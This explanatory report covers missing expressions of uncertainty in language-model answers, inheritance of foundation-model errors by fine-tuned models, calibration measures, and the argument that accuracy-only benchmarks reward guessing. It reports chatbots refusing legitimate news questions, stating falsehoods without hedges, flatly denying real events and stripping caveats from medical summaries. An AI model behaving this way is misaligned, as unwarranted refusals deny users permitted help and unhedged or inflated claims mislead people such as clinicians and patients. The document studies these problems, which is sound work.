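# Missing statements of uncertainty in AI answers, and how a foundation model's errors pass into models fine-tuned from it

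## Uncertainty in words, foundation models and adaptation

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by predicting, one piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Such models answer factual questions fluently, and their wrong answers often read like their right ones. Developers build most specialised systems, such as those for medicine, law or customer service, by taking a general model, known as a foundation model, and training it further on a smaller set of data. Why do language models' answers so often lack any sign of doubt? Does a false claim in the foundation model persist through the further training and reappear in the specialised model?

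In an invented case, a company trains a general model on a large body of text, and the model wrongly learns that a certain blood thinner and a certain antifungal drug are safe to take together. The antifungal slows the breakdown of the blood thinner, so the patient may bleed. A software firm then fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on a clinic's guidelines, letters and past questions, none of which mentions this pair of drugs. A nurse asks the clinic's new assistant about a patient and reads: "Yes, she can take both." The answer doesn't include "I think" or advice to check. Neither the clinic nor the firm introduced the mistake, and the wording gives the nurse no reason to look it up.

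### Words that show doubt

Linguists use the term *epistemic markers* for words and phrases that show how sure a speaker is. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates them with answers to a question about the capital of Mauritania. "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott" contains a weakener, or hedge, which lowers the stated confidence. "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott" contains a strengthener. "It's Nouakchott" is a plain statement, with neither. Readers in the paper's experiments relied on plain statements about as often as on strengthened ones, so plain statements are not neutral.

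*Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) distinguishes hedges in the narrow sense, which blur whether a thing belongs to a category ("a sort of antibiotic"), from "plausibility shields" such as "I think", which lower the speaker's commitment to the whole claim. Evidential markers refer to a source and can signal either certainty or doubt, so an assistant that begins "according to the guideline" may sound certain without using a word like "certainly".

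None of these expressions has a fixed value. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. The meaning also depends on context. Listeners take "possible" to mean something likelier when the condition is deafness than when it is insomnia, even if the two are equally common. People also hedge out of politeness, especially towards someone of higher standing, so a speaker who has no doubt at all can say "You might have misunderstood this paragraph". The human writing used to train language models thus contains hedges that express no uncertainty, and a count of hedges is only a rough guide to doubt.

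In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked native speakers of seven languages to read AI answers with varying degrees of hedging and mark the lowest and highest probability that the AI seemed to give its own answer. The two bounds were 22 to 29 percentage points apart on average, depending on the language, and Japanese speakers gave high-certainty phrases lower probabilities than speakers of the other languages did. The differences between languages are rough because each had only seven to ten raters. The width of the ranges is a more reliable result, and it is evidence against any scheme that converts "probably" into a single number.

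### Intrinsic and linguistic uncertainty

To judge whether a model's wording is too sure, researchers need something to compare the wording with. One option is the truth. Another is the model's own consistency, and Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, built a measure on it. They put the same question to a model many times and counted how often the new answers contradicted the first. *Intrinsic uncertainty* is this tendency to give conflicting answers. *Linguistic uncertainty* is the doubt that the wording conveys to a reader. For an assertion A and k repeated answers (they used 20), the definitions are:

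- conf(A) = 1 − (number of repeated answers that contradict A) / k
- dec(A) = the probability a reader would give to A, judging by the wording alone
- faithfulness of a response = 1 − the average of |dec(A) − conf(A)| over its assertions

"Dec" stands for decisiveness. An answer about Barack Obama might state plainly that he is an American politician and add "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure". Suppose none of the 20 repetitions contradicts the first assertion, while 8 give a different birth year. Confidence is then 1.0 for the first assertion and 0.6 for the second. If readers rate the decisiveness of the plain statement at 1.0 and the hedged one at 0.6, the wording matches the confidence and faithfulness is 1. Without the hedge, readers would rate both at 1.0, so the gap on the birth year would be 0.4, the average gap 0.2, and faithfulness 0.8.

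A model's wording can convey more or less confidence than the model has. *MetaFaith* (2025) gives examples of both from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on PopQA, a question set with many little-known people and works. One reply was "A.R.", although the model's intrinsic confidence in it was low. Yona and colleagues call this *lack of hedging*. Another reply described the author of *The New Troy* as "uncertain" although confidence was high, a case of *unnecessary hedging*. The second example is a little awkward because a vague reply leaves later replies with little to contradict. A clearer example would be a model that names Paris as the capital of France every time but still begins with "I'm not sure, but".

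A simple average overstates a model's faithfulness on easy questions, where its answers are stable and unhedged wording happens to match its confidence. Yona and colleagues therefore average over equal bands of confidence and call the result conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). A model that never hedges scores 0.5, because with decisiveness (dec) fixed at 1, each answer's faithfulness equals its confidence, and confidence spread evenly from 0 to 1 averages 0.5.

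A faithful answer, one whose wording matches the model's intrinsic confidence, can still be false. If the clinic's assistant calls the two drugs safe together in 20 repetitions out of 20, its unhedged answer is faithful, but the patient is in the same danger. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call such cases "honest mistakes" and hold that only better knowledge in the model can fix them. If 8 of the 20 repetitions warn against the combination, the model has doubt it could report, and a hedge would give the nurse a reason to check.

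### Calibration and discrimination

Other measures compare confidence with correctness over many answers. Each answer gets a confidence score between 0 and 1, which may come from the probabilities the model assigns to words, from repeated answers, or from a number the model states on request. Scores are *calibrated* if they match the share of answers that are correct. As Ulmer and colleagues explain, 45 in 100 answers with a score of 0.45 should be correct. In symbols, P(correct | score = p) = p.

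A model's confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for finding its errors. Yona, Geva and Matias give the example of a model that is right 60% of the time and attaches a score of 0.6 to every answer. A clinic assistant that ended every reply with "I am 60% sure" could be calibrated in this way, and the nurse would still not know which replies to look up.

The constant score lacks *discrimination*, the ability to separate correct answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn correct answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting as half. Perfect discrimination gives 1.0 and chance gives 0.5. The constant 0.6 also gives 0.5 because every comparison is a tie. A score can also discriminate perfectly but be badly calibrated. If every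 correct answer gets 0.9 and every wrong one gets 0.8, AUROC is 1.0, but calibration is terrible because none of the answers scored 0.8 is right.

According to Yona and colleagues' 2026 review, published AUROC values on realistic factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. These values are well above chance, but they limit *abstention*, where a model declines to answer when its score is low. A cut-off strict enough to remove most errors also removes many correct answers.

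Calibration and AUROC require an answer key, whereas faithfulness is measured by comparing the certainty expressed in each reply with how consistently the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. Faithfulness is therefore easier to measure where nobody has checked the facts, but it does not detect a mistake that the model repeats consistently.

### From pretraining to a clinic's assistant

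A language model consists mostly of *weights*, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that determine which word it predicts next. In the first stage of training, *pretraining*, the developer runs a huge body of text through the model and adjusts the weights to make the word that actually comes next more probable. Nobody labels the sentences as true or false, so a claim about a drug shapes the weights as a pattern of words, whether it comes from a pharmacology textbook or a mistaken forum post.

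The result is a *base model* in the narrow sense, which continues text but does not reliably behave like an assistant. Many writers also use "base model" for any foundation model that someone builds another model from, so the software firm in the clinic case might use the term for a finished chat model.

*Post-training* turns the pretrained model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects requests with good replies and trains the model to predict those replies. In preference training, which comes next, people compare several replies to one request and pick the best. The developer trains a second model, the *reward model*, to predict their choices, then adjusts the language model so that its replies earn higher predicted scores. This procedure is commonly called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It can pass the raters' preferences on to the assistant,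 including a preference for confident or cautious wording. Zhou and colleagues therefore examined pretrained, instruction-tuned and reward models separately to find where overconfidence originates.

The Stanford report *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for a model trained on broad data that others can adapt to a wide range of tasks. It describes a chain from data creation and curation through training and adaptation to deployment, in which a different organisation may handle each stage. The clinic's supplier may have a copy of the weights without ever seeing the text the model was trained on.

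Developers can adapt a foundation model in several ways. In full fine-tuning, the developer updates every weight, which takes a lot of memory. With low-rank adapters, the developer freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Bommasani and colleagues report that lightweight methods like this sometimes match full fine-tuning while updating a thousandth as many weights. A developer can also continue pretraining on unlabelled text from one field, such as legal documents, before training on a particular task. Or the developer can train a new model on text that an older model generated, which can pass on the older model's errors even though no weights are copied.

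Prompting and retrieval can change a model's answers but, unlike fine-tuning, they leave its weights unchanged. A prompt puts instructions or examples into the model's input, while retrieval searches a database and adds the passages it finds. Bommasani and colleagues count prompting as a kind of adaptation, but it differs fundamentally from fine-tuning in how errors are inherited. A clinic that only prompts a general model is still running that model, so any mistake in its answers about drugs may be the original model's mistake. Retrieval could supply the correct warning about the antifungal, but if the search misses the right passage, the old claim is still in the weights.

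### The two worries as first put

In June 2023 the psychologist Celeste Kidd and Abeba Birhane, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin and the Mozilla Foundation, published a short article in *Science*, "How AI can distort human beliefs". They argued that people constantly signal doubt by saying "I think", pausing before they answer, correcting themselves and stumbling over words, while generative models give confident, fluent answers with none of these signs. In a 2023 press release from Trinity College Dublin, Birhane said that people may therefore accept such answers as accurate, and that the models may distort beliefs more than human speakers do.

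They argued from psychology that people form stronger beliefs when a source seems confident and knowledgeable. People tend to ask when they are unsure and most open to influence, and once an answer has settled the matter, they give later evidence less weight. But the article is a Perspective that argues from earlier research, and it contains no count of model answers. It also claims both that answers lack epistemic markers and that the models themselves have "no uncertainty representations". These claims need separate evidence, because a model could answer every question without hedging while its repeated answers vary a great deal. The claim about answers is too strong as an absolute statement, since models do hedge when a prompt asks them to. Measurements are needed to show how often they hedge unprompted and whether the hedges fall on the doubtful answers.

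The worry that adapted models inherit flaws comes from the Stanford report, which uses *homogenization* for the trend towards building many applications on a few models. An improvement in the shared model benefits everything built on it, but the report warns that flaws are also "blindly inherited by all adapted models". This is plausible because developers usually intend adaptation to be light, so most of what an adapted model contains was there before. Yet the strong wording goes beyond the evidence the report had. Its examples are mainly social biases and security weaknesses, with little about wrong facts, and later chapters are more careful. The interpretability chapter says "we simply do not know" how far different adaptations of one model share mechanisms. The ethics chapter calls for more research and adds that "Homogenization is not inevitable." Different groups of authors wrote the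 chapters, which may explain the change of tone.

*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) tested experimentally whether sharing a foundation model makes outcomes more alike across systems. A test for inherited factual errors is narrower, because it must trace a particular wrong answer to the foundation model. Fine-tuning can remove an error, and a single guideline about the two drugs in the clinic's fine-tuning data might have corrected the assistant. A wrong answer from the assistant also doesn't prove that it inherited the mistake. If the foundation model answered the same question correctly, the mistake arose during fine-tuning and is an *added error*. It is an *inherited error* only if the assistant gives the wrong answer because the foundation model already had the same error. To show this, an investigator has to put the question to both models and rule out that the fine-tuning data contained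 the same mistake.

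## How often generated answers state uncertainty

Zhou and colleagues supplied the kind of count that Kidd and Birhane's article lacked. Between June and November 2023 they tested nine language models, including GPT-4, Claude-2 and three sizes of LLaMA-2, on 284 four-option questions from MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects. They put every question to every model with 49 prompts and collected 125,244 answers. One prompt, the base template, gave only the question and the options. Another 8 asked for step-by-step reasoning, 24 asked the model to state how certain it was, and 16 asked for both.

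To find epistemic markers, the team read through answers, wrote search patterns for the phrases they saw, and checked random samples of 100 by hand. They repeated this process six times, until the patterns were right more than 90% of the time. The final list had 76 strengtheners and 105 weakeners.

With the base prompt, only 5% of answers contained a marker of any kind. Asking the models for reasoning raised the share to 16%, and asking for a certainty level raised it to 65%.

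When the models did use markers of certainty or uncertainty, most leaned towards certainty. Excluding the base prompt, 20% of answers contained a strengthener and 14% a weakener, while many others contained a marker somewhere in between. Six of the nine models used significantly more strengtheners than weakeners. Claude-2 used the two more evenly, and two of the smaller models, LLaMA-2 7B and Claude-Instant, used more weakeners than strengtheners.

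Answers with strengtheners were wrong 47% of the time, compared with 68% for answers with weakeners, so the markers were only weakly related to correctness. Zhou and colleagues also report that 17% of all wrong answers contained a strengthener, which implies that roughly 55% of all answers were wrong. Answers with strengtheners were therefore wrong only about eight points less often than answers overall. Most of the prompts asked for a marker, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary chat.

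The 5% figure needs care too, because it doesn't show how many of the plain statements needed a hedge. Zhou and colleagues didn't measure how often repeated answers conflicted, and a plain statement is a fault only if the model was unsure or the matter is open. For example, one question asks for the length of a SHA-1 digest (a fixed-length code computed from a file), and a model that reliably picks 160 bits doesn't need to hedge. Multiple-choice questions also discourage hedging, because "(A)" is a complete reply, so the same models might have hedged more in conversation.

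### Search tools and news assistants

Commercial AI products that search the web answer in free text, so they can express uncertainty. In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight of them. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, reports the results. The testers chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers, pasted an excerpt from each article into every tool, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They used only excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

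The tools gave incorrect answers to more than 60% of the 1,600 queries. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles and never declined to answer. It signalled a lack of confidence in only 15 answers, so at least 119 of its wrong answers came with no warning.

This is stronger evidence of missing hedges than the MMLU count, because a tool that hasn't found an article has no good basis for naming one. The testers thought it very likely that repeating a query would give different outputs, but they ran each query only once and so didn't check. If they were right, many of these answers were unstable as well as wrong, and a hedge would have accurately reflected the model's uncertainty.

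Declining to answer differs from hedging because a hedged answer still gives the reader something to check, and because a refusal may have nothing to do with doubt. Gemini turned down some excerpts because they appeared to concern politics, even where the publisher allowed Google's crawler to read the site. Copilot declined more questions than it answered, although none of the 20 publishers blocked its crawler.

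Abstention also complicates comparisons of accuracy. Perplexity Pro and Grok 3, both paid products, answered more queries correctly than their free counterparts but also gave more wrong answers, mainly because they declined less often. Suppose one tool gets 40 questions out of 100 right and 20 wrong, and declines the other 40, while a second gets 50 right and 50 wrong. The second has the higher accuracy, but half of its answers are wrong, compared with a third of the first tool's. A useful evaluation therefore needs separate counts of right, wrong and declined answers. It should also include a record of which wrong answers were hedged, but few evaluations do.

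The largest test of news answers is the public broadcasters' study *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (BBC/European Broadcasting Union, 2025). In it, 22 organisations in 18 countries put questions in 14 languages to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers to a common set of 30 questions and found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, and 20% of answers had significant problems with accuracy. The assistants refused only 17 (0.5%) of the wider set of 3,113 questions, which included local ones.

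The BBC/EBU report has a chapter on over-confidence but no count of how often answers hedged. The journalists rated answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising and the separation of fact from opinion, and discussed tone only in examples and comments. One BBC evaluator complained that Gemini filled a gap with an explanation when the accurate answer was "we don't know". When the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini replied that this had not happened and that the user might be thinking of a science-fiction film. Two astronauts had in fact spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days.

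Flat denials of this kind appeared again in early 2026. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) describes a test by *Wired* magazine in which some chatbots gave wildly inaccurate answers about the US capture of Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. The test covered only one news event, so it is weak evidence of how often chatbots give such answers.

A low refusal rate can be good or bad. The toolkit that the BBC and EBU published with their report lists refusing a legitimate news question and using an over-confident tone as separate faults. An assistant that answers 99.5% of questions could be fine if it marked the doubtful answers, but the broadcasters' ratings can't show how often the four assistants did that.

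### Caveats lost in summaries and paraphrases

In all of these tests, the model had to add statements of uncertainty itself. Summaries and paraphrases provide a clearer test because the source already contains the caveats and the model only has to keep them.

In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three ways of broadening a conclusion: dropping the reference to a particular group or quantity, changing a result from the past tense to the present, and turning a description into a recommendation. In one abstract, researchers reported that a weekly dose of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, improved blood sugar control more than a placebo did over 26 weeks in young people on specified treatments. The summary by Meta's LLaMA 3.3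 described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this sort. When Peters and Chin-Yee asked models to summarize the abstracts, the number rose to 46 for DeepSeek, 65 for ChatGPT-4o and 89 for LLaMA 3.3. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies increased the number for most of them, including from 46 to 87 for DeepSeek. In a separate comparison on full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek than in summaries experts wrote for a medical digest.

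Anthropic's Claude models did better, and none differed significantly from the original abstracts. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced broad conclusions in 40 of 100 summaries, twice the number in the originals, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.064).

Peters and Chin-Yee measured how widely a claim applies, which overlaps only partly with how sure it sounds. Many of the broadened summaries still contained "suggests" or "may". A summary could also count as broadened just for changing the tense. Writing that coffee "does not" increase irregular heartbeats, where the researchers wrote "did not", matters much less than dropping the age group, dose and length of a drug trial. Peters and Chin-Yee also didn't judge whether the broader claims were true. Their counts are best read as a measure of how often summaries dropped limits on a claim, sometimes harmlessly.

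Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured lost hedges directly in *From 'May' to 'Is'*. They gave five models single sentences from scientific papers and chest X-ray reports, and asked them to paraphrase each sentence or rewrite it for newspaper readers or patients. In one X-ray report, a radiologist had offered chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone. The small model Qwen3 8B paraphrased this as a statement that lung disease was the cause.

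Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, compared the certainty of each original with that of its rewritten version, without knowing which was which. The main results were:

- Between 38% and 64% of paraphrased scientific findings changed in stated certainty, depending on the model.
- For findings rewritten as news, the range was 44% to 75%. Human-written news versions of the same findings changed in 24% of cases, although the journalists hadn't worked to the same instructions.
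- For paraphrased X-ray sentences, the range was 24% to 38%.

Most models raised the certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. When Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly paraphrased its own output for the medical sentences, 20% of them were more certain than the original after one round and 40% after five. This matters for a hospital where one program summarises a report and another rewrites the summary for the patient.

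Certainty is difficult to judge, which makes these percentages less reliable. When 129 people rated 240 of the pairs, their agreement was only about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4 mini matched the average human judgement better than a typical individual did, so the totals are more reliable than any single judgement. Slight changes count as well as large ones, which raises the totals.

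Belem and colleagues tested whether models drop a hedge when they have good reason to believe the claim. They asked the models what they believed about each scientific finding and found no meaningful relation between belief and the direction of the change, so better knowledge doesn't seem to explain the lost hedges.

### Finding the right word for a given risk

A model that expresses uncertainty may still choose the wrong words for it. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested this without relying on the models' own knowledge. It gave nine models sets of 100 simulated risk estimates for floods, cancer, bets and other events, and asked them to choose two descriptions from fixed lists. They described how likely the event was on a scale from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and how firm the prediction was on a scale from "completely certain"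 to "completely uncertain".

They then scored whether models used stronger words for higher numbers, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a penalty for words that a model never used. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood, far ahead of most of the others, but 0.37 on uncertainty, where no model scored above 0.40. The models kept choosing middling phrases such as "somewhat certain" regardless of how tightly the estimates clustered. Stating the centre and firmness of the prediction in the prompt didn't help, so the models seem to struggle with choosing words rather than with the calculation.

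The low uncertainty scores probably exaggerate the problem. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues varied the firmness of the predictions within a fairly narrow range. For an event with a likelihood of about 45%, the standard deviation of the estimates ranged from less than 2 percentage points to about 7. A model that never chose "completely uncertain" for such data was arguably right, but it scored lower for not using the phrase. When the researchers instead scored the answers against the spread of the estimates, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. It was still much worse at describing the firmness of a prediction than at describing a likelihood.

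Calibration also varies by language. Terranova and colleagues asked 23 open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages and had them express their confidence in several ways. Calibration was significantly better in English than in every other language except French, where the lead was not significant. Language was still linked to calibration after adjusting for differences in accuracy. Some hedges conveyed too much confidence and others too little. Some conveyed less than 25% confidence in an answer to a four-option question, although a random guess would be right 25% of the time. In a check on free-text answers from mid-sized models, the confidence conveyed by the wording differed from the share of correct answers by 49 percentage points on average. Because the prompts asked the models to state their confidence, these results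 don't show how often models hedge unasked.

Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested whether phrases such as "fairly confident" have a stable meaning for a given model by recording how often the model was right when it used each one. The rates were consistent on new questions of the same kind but not on different kinds of data. A clinic that worked out how often its assistant was right when it hedged on general medical questions couldn't assume the same rate for drug interactions.

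### Changes since 2023

None of the later studies repeats Zhou and colleagues' count with the base prompt, so no newer figure is directly comparable to their 5%. The trend can only be estimated from less exact comparisons, which give conflicting results.

Refusals of news questions became rarer between 2024 and 2025. The BBC/EBU study found a refusal rate of 0.5%, down from 3% in an earlier BBC round published in February 2025. It also cites NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, which found that chatbots failed to answer 31% of its test questions in August 2024 and none a year later. NewsGuard linked the change to live web search and to a rise in false answers. In the BBC's two rounds, however, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%. This comparison is loose because the second round used the free consumer versions of the assistants, but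 it suggests that fewer refusals don't necessarily mean more bad answers.

For summaries, Peters and Chin-Yee found that newer models mostly did worse. On the medical abstracts, broad conclusions rose from 51 in 100 with LLaMA 2 to 89 with LLaMA 3.3, and from 50 with GPT-4 Turbo to 65 with ChatGPT-4o. The rate was lower, at 41, with the even newer ChatGPT-4.5. They used some models through a programming interface and others through the public website, where they couldn't control the settings, which may explain part of the change.

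The most recent figures are from Belem and colleagues, who ran two of their tasks on larger models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The table gives the share of sentences that became more or less certain.

| Model | Science rewritten as news: more certain | Less certain | X-ray paraphrase: more certain | Less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% | 16% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% | 17% | 10% |
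| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% | 16% | 3% |

When rewriting news sentences, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash raised the certainty more often than they lowered it, while GPT-5.4 weakened claims twice as often as it strengthened them. On the X-ray sentences, all three raised certainty more often than they lowered it. Larger models weren't reliably better at preserving certainty. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of fewer news sentences than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (56% against 75%), but the two changed nearly the same share of X-ray sentences. GPT-5.4 did slightly worse on news than the much smaller GPT-5.4 nano.

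It is therefore unclear whether models omit uncertainty less often than they used to. As of mid-2026, how often they did so depended heavily on the model and the task, and developers have released stronger models since. In the X-ray task, where omitting a "possibly" could affect treatment, each of the three models still made about one sentence in six more certain than the radiologist had.

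## Mathematical arguments that training and scoring reward guessing

Counts of model answers show how often doubt goes unstated, but not why. In an influential paper published in *Nature* in April 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that guessing has two causes. First, pretraining produces some false statements even if every sentence in the training text is true. Second, developers compare models on tests where a guess can earn a point and "I don't know" can't, so models that guess score higher. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI. Most of the argument had already appeared in a preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). Both versions use *hallucination* in its common sense of a plausible falsehood generated by a model.

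### Generating true statements and recognising them

Kalai and colleagues prove that, under the conditions of their theorem, a pretrained model that is bad at sorting statements into true and false must also generate falsehoods.

A language model assigns a probability to every text, so anyone can use it as a classifier: label a statement valid if its probability is above some cut-off, and an error otherwise. The proof imagines testing this classifier on a mixture. Half of the statements come from the training text, which is assumed to be entirely true, and the other half are false statements picked at random. Theorem 1 in the *Nature* article is then:

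err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- V is the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of statements in each.
- err is the probability that a statement generated by the model is in E.
- err_iiv is the share of the test mixture that the classifier mislabels, using 1/|E| as the cut-off. "IIV" stands for "is it valid".
- δ (delta) measures miscalibration. Take all the statements to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, and add up those probabilities. δ is the gap between this total and the total probability of the same statements in the training distribution.

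The proof looks separately at false statements that the classifier accepts and true ones that it rejects. Half of the test is spread evenly over |E| false statements, so each makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. The classifier accepts a false statement only if the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice its share of the test. Accepted false statements therefore add at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's.

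Suppose the true statements below the cut-off have a total probability r in the training distribution. They make up r/2 of the test, and the classifier gets all of them wrong. The model must place at least r − δ of its probability below the cut-off. True statements can take up at most |V|/|E| of that, since there are at most |V| of them and the model gives each a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least r − δ − |V|/|E|, must go to false statements, which gives the two correction terms.

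The bound is nearly tight when a model has to guess a birthday. Suppose the model has no information about when someone was born and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. That probability, 1/365, is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. The classifier is right about the false dates and wrong about the true one, so err_iiv is one half. No date is above the cut-off, so δ is 0. The bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is almost exactly the model's real error rate of 364/365.

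In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala (2025) put the theorem roughly as "if you can't distinguish valid from invalid, you will hallucinate". He then pointed out that this can't be quite true, because a model that always says "I don't know" never states a falsehood. The theorem accounts for this case through its δ term. Such a model puts all its probability on a reply that is much rarer in the training text, so δ is large and the bound no longer guarantees any errors.

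Pretraining keeps δ small. Its objective, the cross-entropy loss, penalises a model for giving low probability to the text that occurs. Suppose the probabilities of all statements above the cut-off are multiplied by a common factor, and all probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. Kalai and colleagues show that the loss changes at a rate equal to δ as the factor moves away from 1. If δ were large, this simple adjustment would improve the model's predictions, and training would normally have made it already.

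This requirement is much weaker than calibration in the usual sense, because it compares totals at a single cut-off. Even a model that gives every text the same probability meets it. The assumption is therefore easier to accept for pretrained models. Post-training has other goals and can make δ large, so the theorem doesn't imply that a finished assistant must make errors.

### Facts that appear once in the training text

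Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already proved a result about "arbitrary" facts, which a model can't work out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues extended it to cover questions and abstentions. In their version each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others, and "I don't know" also counts as valid. With a probability of at least 99%, any model trained on N examples satisfies:

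err ≥ sr − 2/E_min − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr, the *singleton rate*, is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by N. E_min is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, which is 364 for birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should give false birthdays at least about 20% of the time.

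The singleton rate estimates how much is missing from the data. Suppose a collector nets 100 butterflies, and 20 of them belong to species caught only once. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is then roughly 20%. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

A calibrated model can get every singleton right and still have an error rate close to the theorem's lower bound. The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* constructs such a model, which memorises every answer in its training text, including those that appear only once. It errs only on questions that the text never answered, where it picks an answer at random.

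The 20% figure also requires a lot of data. With a million training examples, the term containing N is 0.12, which lowers the guaranteed error rate to about 8%. With 100 million, the rate is about 18%.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't remove the problem. In the theorem's setting, a calibrated model can learn to abstain on a given question as often as writers do. That rate reflects what the writers knew, which may have little to do with what the model has learned. Obituaries, for example, usually give a date of birth, so a model that imitates them will learn to supply a date whether or not it has learned the right one.

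The theorem doesn't cover several common sources of error. Drug interactions aren't arbitrary facts, since pharmacology gives some basis for predicting them. If the clinic's foundation model learned from a mistaken forum post that the two drugs were safe together, the assumption of error-free training text also fails. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the training text contains falsehoods, but they don't analyze that case formally. The result explains why a foundation model would have errors to pass on even after perfect data cleaning, but not which ones.

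A low singleton rate doesn't guarantee correct answers either. Books and articles usually get several mentions online, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store such facts. Rare facts also can't explain errors in counting letters. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", the model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. It processes text in chunks such as "EEP", which hides the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D.

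Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the original theorem on small models that predict each item from the one before it, trained on 10,000 film records. As the share of facts seen only once in training rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to 50%. This is compatible with the theorem's bound, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration also rose.

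They then fine-tuned four older language models on made-up biographies. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training made T5-small, one of the four, more miscalibrated and cut its false statements by about 40%. This fits the theorem, which allows fewer errors when miscalibration is higher. But late repetition increased false statements in the two GPT-2 models, so miscalibration doesn't reduce errors reliably. None of the four models resembles a modern assistant in size or training. The two researchers who proved the original theorem also reviewed the paper for the journal.

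### The expected score of a guess

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" when it lacks an answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages this.

Suppose a model's answer has a 60% chance of being correct. Plain accuracy scoring gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so guessing has an expected score of 0.6, while "I don't know" scores 0. Any guess with a chance of being correct has a higher expected score than abstaining, even a random guess at someone's birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance. This holds for every test that marks answers only as right or wrong and counts abstentions as wrong.

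A penalty for errors can reverse the ranking. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, the same guess has an expected score of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and abstaining is better. In general, let q be the probability that the answer is right and L the penalty for an error. Answering beats abstaining when:

- q − L(1 − q) > 0
- q(1 + L) > L
- q > L/(1 + L)

The threshold is therefore t = L/(1 + L). A penalty of 1 makes it worth answering above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. (The preprint mistakenly pairs 75% with a penalty of 2.) A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving t points for an abstention. At t = 0.75, the model that is 60% sure would get an expected 0.6 points for answering and a certain 0.75 for abstaining.

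Penalties of this kind are old, and some school and university entrance exams have used them. Kalai and colleagues add that evaluators should state the penalty in the question itself, which they call an *open rubric*. If the penalty isn't stated, no single policy suits every test, because a model that often abstains does badly on tests scored by accuracy and a model that always guesses does badly on tests with penalties. They also want open rubrics in the main benchmarks, because a few separate hallucination tests can't offset the many benchmarks that reward guessing.

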